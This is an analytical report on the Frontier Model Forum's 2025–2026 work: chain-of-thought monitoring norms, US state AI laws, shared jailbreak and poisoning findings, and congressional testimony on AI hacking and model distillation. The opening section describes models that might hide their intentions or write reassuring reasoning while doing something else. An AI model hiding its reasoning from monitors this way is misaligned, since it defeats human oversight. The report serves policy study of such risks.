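Many advanced models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. A person or another program can check this text, called the chain of thought, for signs that the model is planning to deceive someone or cheat on a task. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 paper endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, among others, argued that this ability to check models' reasoning might be fragile and that developers should consider how their decisions affect it.

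The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) builds on that paper. Standard models can't reason at length without writing their reasoning down, so a harmful plan that needs a lot of thought will probably leave traces in the text. Monitoring won't catch harms that need little thought, and the written reasoning doesn't always match what the model is computing. More advanced models may also learn to hide their intentions.

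The Forum recommended four norms. Developers should create and publish tests of how easy a model's reasoning is to monitor, and report their results once standard tests exist. They should avoid training the reasoning to "look nice", since a model could learn to write reassuring reasoning while doing something else. They should prefer designs that need written reasoning, at least until researchers can learn as much by examining a model's internal workings. They should also give monitorability significant weight in design decisions, which might mean passing up a small gain in capability.

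These are the Forum's most demanding recommendations, because following them could reduce the performance of a company's models. But the Forum qualified two of them with "all else equal" and added that other considerations might override several of them. It also declined to recommend that companies publish their models' reasoning, arguing that publication would tempt them to clean it up. The argument is good, but it also suits companies that would rather not show that reasoning to competitors.

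*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers give outside researchers access and disclose four indicators covering the quality of the reasoning and how well monitoring works. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* had introduced a large set of tests before the Forum's brief appeared. It found that longer reasoning was easier to monitor, and that monitoring only a model's actions and final answers worked far less well than reading its reasoning.

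### How the practices enter law

The Forum can't make anyone follow its recommendations, but governments can make the same practices legal duties. California did so first with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a frontier AI framework, follow it, and describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". It doesn't name the Forum, but a brief that records an agreement among six leading developers is an obvious candidate for a source of such practices. A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why.

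New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act. According to *Wrapping up 2025* (2025), a newsletter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, developers must describe in detail how they handle each part of their framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Violations carry penalties of $1 million or more. The Act also creates a state office to assess frontier models. That month, the White House ordered federal agencies to discourage "burdensome" state AI laws. Illinois lawmakers have taken up their own bill, SB 315.

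The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes similar measures. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that do can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is enforced with fines. METR (2025) drafted a sample framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the code and secondarily on common elements of company policies. The two seem to overlap substantially, since METR could combine them. But the Future of Life Institute judged in late 2025 that companies' practices still fell short of the rigor and transparency described in the code.

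A formal technical standard would be another route, and one, INCITS 594, has been proposed in the US. Standards can become binding if regulators write them into rules or customers write them into contracts.

Most of these measures require companies to have a plan and explain it, but let them set their own thresholds. Newer proposals go further. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in November that California had unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors at AI labs. Independent monitors would fill the gap left by voluntary outside assessment.

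### How outsiders rate the frameworks

Outside reviewers have mostly judged the companies' frameworks rather than the Forum's own documents. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. It didn't grade Amazon or Microsoft. None of the five companies from outside the Forum scored above a D. The gap doesn't show that membership improves a framework, because the Forum admits only companies that already publish guidelines for managing risk. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use.

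More worryingly, the reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Forum had presented the possibility of a pause as part of the purpose of thresholds.

A company that sets its own standards and judges its own test results can still withhold a model, as OpenAI did in September 2026. According to Reuters, OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which its safety chief said had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests.

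Supporters of voluntary practices can argue that these practices make later legislation easier to write. California and New York didn't have to invent the frontier AI framework, because companies had spent two years writing and revising their own. This fits Anderljung and colleagues' view of self-regulation as a first step. The Forum's own influence is harder to show, since lawmakers could read the companies' frameworks directly.

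There is strong evidence that the Forum mostly codifies what its members already do. Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks before the Forum wrote about them, the biosafety threshold came from the members' existing thresholds, and Anthropic had drafted a way to rate jailbreaks. Codifying is still useful because it shows where companies use the same words to mean different things, but the Forum has been slow to settle those differences. In May 2025, the Forum wrote that it "may be useful to establish consensus" on what counts as "significant" help to an attacker, and the cyber report repeated that sentence word for word nine months later.

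## Information sharing, Chinese model copying and antitrust law, 2025 to 2026

The Forum publishes its briefs, but its members also learn things about their models that would be dangerous to publish. If Anthropic found a jailbreak that also worked on Google's models, posting it online would help attackers, and saying nothing would leave those models vulnerable. In March 2025 all six members signed a voluntary agreement that lets them exchange this kind of information in confidence.

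The Forum spent about a year working out the scope and the legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It also tried the idea out on published work, alerting researchers at the other companies when Anthropic described several jailbreaks and when OpenAI released its threat intelligence reports. Only members can take part, and the agreement covers three categories of information:

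- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards. Jailbreaks count, and so does data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, including who might be behind them and what methods they use.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping with CBRN weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

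The agreement also limits what a company can do with a rival's information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety or security. For example, a company may use the information to fix its own systems, write better tests, or create training data that closes a known safety gap, but not to make a more competitive product. Without that rule, companies would find it hard to share the third category of information, because news that a rival's model has gained a dangerous new ability is also commercially useful.

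In February 2026 the Forum reported that members had exchanged the kinds of information the agreement covers. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, questions about biology or hacking that a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask. In May it said the exchanges had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

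Outsiders can't check how well this information sharing works. The Forum doesn't publish the number of warnings, a breakdown by company, or any example of a flaw that one company found and another fixed. All six companies could be trading warnings every week, or two of them could be doing nearly all the sharing. A company can also keep quiet about an embarrassing failure, since the agreement is voluntary. Some secrecy is necessary, but publishing how many warnings members sent and how many led to a fix wouldn't help attackers.

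The channel is also narrower than the Forum's founding mandate, which covered governments as well as companies. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to include governments and working to bring in other frontier AI companies.

### Sharing, reporting and response

In its slides for a May 14, 2026 workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Frontier Model Forum distinguished information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, which people often confuse with it. Suppose a company discovers a jailbreak that gets its model to write working attack software. Telling other developers so they can check their own models is information sharing. If a criminal then uses the jailbreak to attack a hospital, the company may have to notify a government authority, which is incident reporting. Incident response is blocking the criminal, repairing the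 safeguard and helping the hospital recover.

The Forum runs only the first of these and says it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting, but it has views on how governments should design the rules. Its main worry is that a company could trigger a legal duty to report by telling its peers about a problem. Companies would then share less, which would weaken the channel most likely to catch problems early. It also warns that a very broad definition of "incident" would bury regulators in trivial reports, and that a vague one would lead each company to report different things. Deadlines that assume a company has already found the cause would produce hasty and unreliable reports. A government that receives reports can't necessarily act on them, so it needs to build up staff and procedures at the same time.

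These warnings are reasonable, but they come from an organization whose members would have to do the reporting, and most of the warnings favor narrower duties. For example, the Forum would leave near misses and early warning signs mostly to voluntary sharing. This would encourage candor between companies, but regulators would hear about many of the most informative events only if a company chose to tell them. The warning about deadlines matters for the 72-hour limit in New York's RAISE Act. A short deadline is workable if the first report only has to describe what happened and the explanation can follow later.

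### Was AI hacking on trend?

Meserole testified before the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection on June 4, 2026. In April, Anthropic had restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. President Trump had signed an executive order on June 2 creating a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to such models.

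Meserole argued in his written statement (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026) that the new models' hacking skills followed a long-standing trend and should not have surprised anyone. His main evidence was an early 2025 forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would rise from roughly 60 percent to 87 percent by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80 percent at the start of 2026, and Mythos scored 93 percent, which he called only slightly above the projection.

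The forecast comes from Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They worked in two steps. First they fitted a straight line to predict a leading model's Elo rating, a score based on which of two models' answers people prefer, from its release date:

Elo = c × date + d

Then they converted the rating into a test score with an S-shaped curve, σ, that runs from 0 to 1:

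score = σ(e × Elo + f)

They estimated c, d, e and f from existing models. The 87 percent forecast was for high "elicitation", meaning that engineers have worked hard on the tools and instructions around the model. The forecast for a simple setup was 54 percent. Meserole was right to use the higher figure, because companies report their best scores.

His numbers for coding are correct. Pimpale and colleagues forecast a score of 90 percent around March 2026, and Mythos passed it by April. But in the same figures, the best models went from seven points below the forecast to slightly above it within a few months, which was an unusually large step even though the long-run trend held.

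The bigger problem is that a coding test is only indirect evidence of hacking ability. In SWE-bench Verified, a model gets a description of a bug and has to fix it. A hacker has to find a flaw that nobody has described, then build an exploit that uses it to take control of a system. The skills overlap but may improve at different speeds.

Pimpale and colleagues also made a forecast for hacking itself, which Meserole didn't mention. They used Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, and the result was very different.

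| Test | Forecast for January 2026 | Expected date for 90% (95% range) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) | About 80% in early 2026, then 93% for Mythos |
| Cybench (hacking) | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) | 100% for Mythos in April 2026, on 35 of the 40 puzzles |

Mythos reached this level about eight months before the forecasters' best guess, at the edge of their range. Meserole cited its perfect Cybench score and wrote that it had completed every task, but Anthropic explained in its April 2026 system card that it had run only 35 of the 40 tasks because of technical constraints. Even if Mythos had failed the other five, it would have scored 87.5 percent, still far ahead of the forecast.

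This undercuts Meserole's in-person statement to the subcommittee that models' ability to find and exploit flaws was "clearly in line with empirical forecasts from over a year ago". It doesn't prove that hacking ability jumped in April, since progress could have been steady but faster than forecast. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they didn't account for new models that reason at length before answering.

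Other measurements also suggest a break in the trend. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures progress by how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that a model can do reliably. In February 2026 it estimated that this time had been doubling every 4.7 months. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both significantly outperformed that trend, though it was unclear whether this was a one-off. Over the same period, METR found a steady doubling time of about four months for software tasks. Meserole's main example was therefore a poor guide, because coding stayed close to its trend while hacking progressed faster than its trend.

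A week after the hearing, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index. It put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. These tests mostly measure how well a model exploits flaws.

Meserole had better evidence that earlier models could find flaws. He noted that an AI agent had found a flaw in the SQLite database in 2024, that Berkeley researchers had used the leading models of spring 2025 to find 15 unknown flaws, and that Google's Big Sleep agent had found about 20 by that summer. Epoch AI agreed that earlier models were already very good at this. In May 2026, 21 organizations reported 262 percent more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in model credits for the search, so higher spending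 may explain much of the rise. In curl, a heavily checked open-source tool, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz took a position close to Meserole's in *Claude Mythos #3*. He thought Mythos was not a break in the trend, given the time elapsed and the model's greater size, but that the renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a break itself.

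Meserole was therefore right about the direction and about finding flaws, but wrong about how fast models were learning to exploit them. Anthropic, a Forum member, had called Mythos a "step-change" in both finding and exploiting flaws. Meserole said he stressed the trend as a "wake-up call", not to play down the danger. He told the subcommittee that this was the third time in a few years that AI had surprised policymakers but not experts, after ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek. That is a good argument for better communication, but it also reflects partly on the Forum's own efforts, since Meserole wrote that he had joined because he believed in building channels from industry to the public and policymakers.

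### Adversarial distillation

Meserole's other main concern was adversarial distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a competitor's model at large scale and against the competitor's terms of service. In ordinary distillation, a common way to make a cheaper model, a developer has a strong "teacher" model answer many questions and trains a "student" model to give similar answers.

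Meserole argued that the student picks up the teacher's abilities but not its safeguards. This is mostly right. A company's filters and account checks run on its own servers, so a copy doesn't include them. A student could learn to refuse dangerous requests if its training data contained refusals, but the people making the copy can leave those out. The teacher's safeguards still give some protection, since a teacher that refuses to write an exploit doesn't provide an example to learn from, though its general programming skill can still pass to the student.

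Meserole worried that distillation could help foreign rivals improve their own models faster and use them against American infrastructure. He also worried that if a developer released a distilled model openly, anyone could use its abilities without a company monitoring them. In 2020 he had wanted to keep China from buying the machines that make advanced chips, and now he wanted to protect what American models produce. He wrote that any effort to secure US infrastructure "will be ineffective" without a parallel effort against distillation.

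According to the hearing transcript *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), Sandra Joyce of Google said that criminals don't need the newest models, and that one had already developed an exploit with an existing model and some custom software around it. Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, said that much of the needed security work was basic and didn't require frontier models. This work would help whether or not China copied anything.

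Meserole also told the subcommittee that the gap between leading American and foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to about four to six months, while a "robust ecosystem" for distilling American models had developed. He suspected that the two were related. Distillation probably contributed, but Chinese companies also do their own research, and he did not estimate how much of the change came from copying.

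Cable wanted the United States to compete by funding its own open models, because American companies used Chinese ones for their performance. When a congressman asked about this, Meserole replied that the Forum focused on safety and security and that he couldn't comment on development.

### The antitrust question

Meserole thought companies could do more against distillation together, because the information needed to spot it is scattered among many of them. Antitrust law makes such cooperation difficult. Anthropic can make its own business decision to cut off a customer it suspects of copying, but if six competitors agree to cut off the same customer, a court might see an illegal boycott.

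Meserole told the subcommittee that Forum members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. In April, Bloomberg had reported that AI companies were working together to detect distillation. Both accounts can be true, since companies can compare signs of copying without agreeing on how to respond. But they suggest that the most useful part of the cooperation, working out how to counter distillation, was missing.

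Antitrust concerns limit joint action, but individual companies could still act, so these concerns don't explain everything that companies fail to do. Joyce said that in January Google had taken down a network called IPIDEA, which hides where internet traffic comes from, and had disrupted more than 500 groups that used it for distillation and other purposes.

Meserole asked for clear guidance on what security information companies could share under antitrust and export control law, especially about distillation. He also wanted to know when the government might have to disclose sensitive information that companies gave it voluntarily. He did not ask for an exemption from antitrust law.

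In September, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Three of the four companies belong to the Forum. A slowdown is very different from exchanging jailbreaks, and a lawsuit doesn't show that anyone broke the law. But the case makes the members' caution easier to understand, because it shows that competitors can be sued over what they say about safety.

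Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views on the question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, close to what Meserole had requested in June. A broad exemption could protect agreements that have little to do with safety, and guidance would be easier to limit to specific threats.

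### Voluntary or mandatory vetting

The sharpest disagreement at the hearing was over whether developers should be free to decline government testing. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, said the country was fortunate that Anthropic had warned the government and given defenders a head start with Mythos. Nothing had stopped the company from releasing the model to everyone or selling it to the highest bidder. He welcomed the executive order but said a voluntary framework left the public "just crossing our fingers" that the next developer would behave as well as Anthropic had.

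Delia Ramirez of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, wanted binding rules instead of voluntary pledges, with companies required to prove their systems safe before releasing them. She pointed to her state's SB 315, which had just reached the governor and would require outside audits of frontier developers' safety practices.

Magaziner asked all the witnesses whether vetting should be mandatory. Meserole didn't answer. Cable preferred the voluntary approach, because he thought wide access helped defenders and that openly available models were only a few months behind anyway. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had warned in his opening statement that the government could use early access to find flaws and keep them secret for surveillance.

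He did respond when Magaziner asked which part of government should do the vetting. He said the work needed real expertise and praised the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests advanced models with developers' voluntary cooperation. He didn't say that CAISI should be in charge, and again didn't say whether companies should have a choice.

Meserole's silence was consistent with the promise he had made at the start to "refrain from advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures", in line with the Forum's policy against lobbying. He endorsed no bill, but he did write that policymakers "should focus on" making existing information channels work for frontier AI instead of creating entirely new ones. The channels he listed included companies' voluntary arrangements with CAISI, the Forum's own agreement, and older industry groups for sharing information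 about cyber threats. He argued that building on relationships people already trusted would be faster.

Meserole's argument is practical, but it is also a policy position that suits the Forum's members. Clearer antitrust guidance would lower their legal risk, and relying on existing channels would leave them mostly in control of what they disclose. Mandatory vetting, the subject he offered no opinion on, would take away some of that control. By his own account, the existing channels had also left policymakers poorly informed about where AI was heading.
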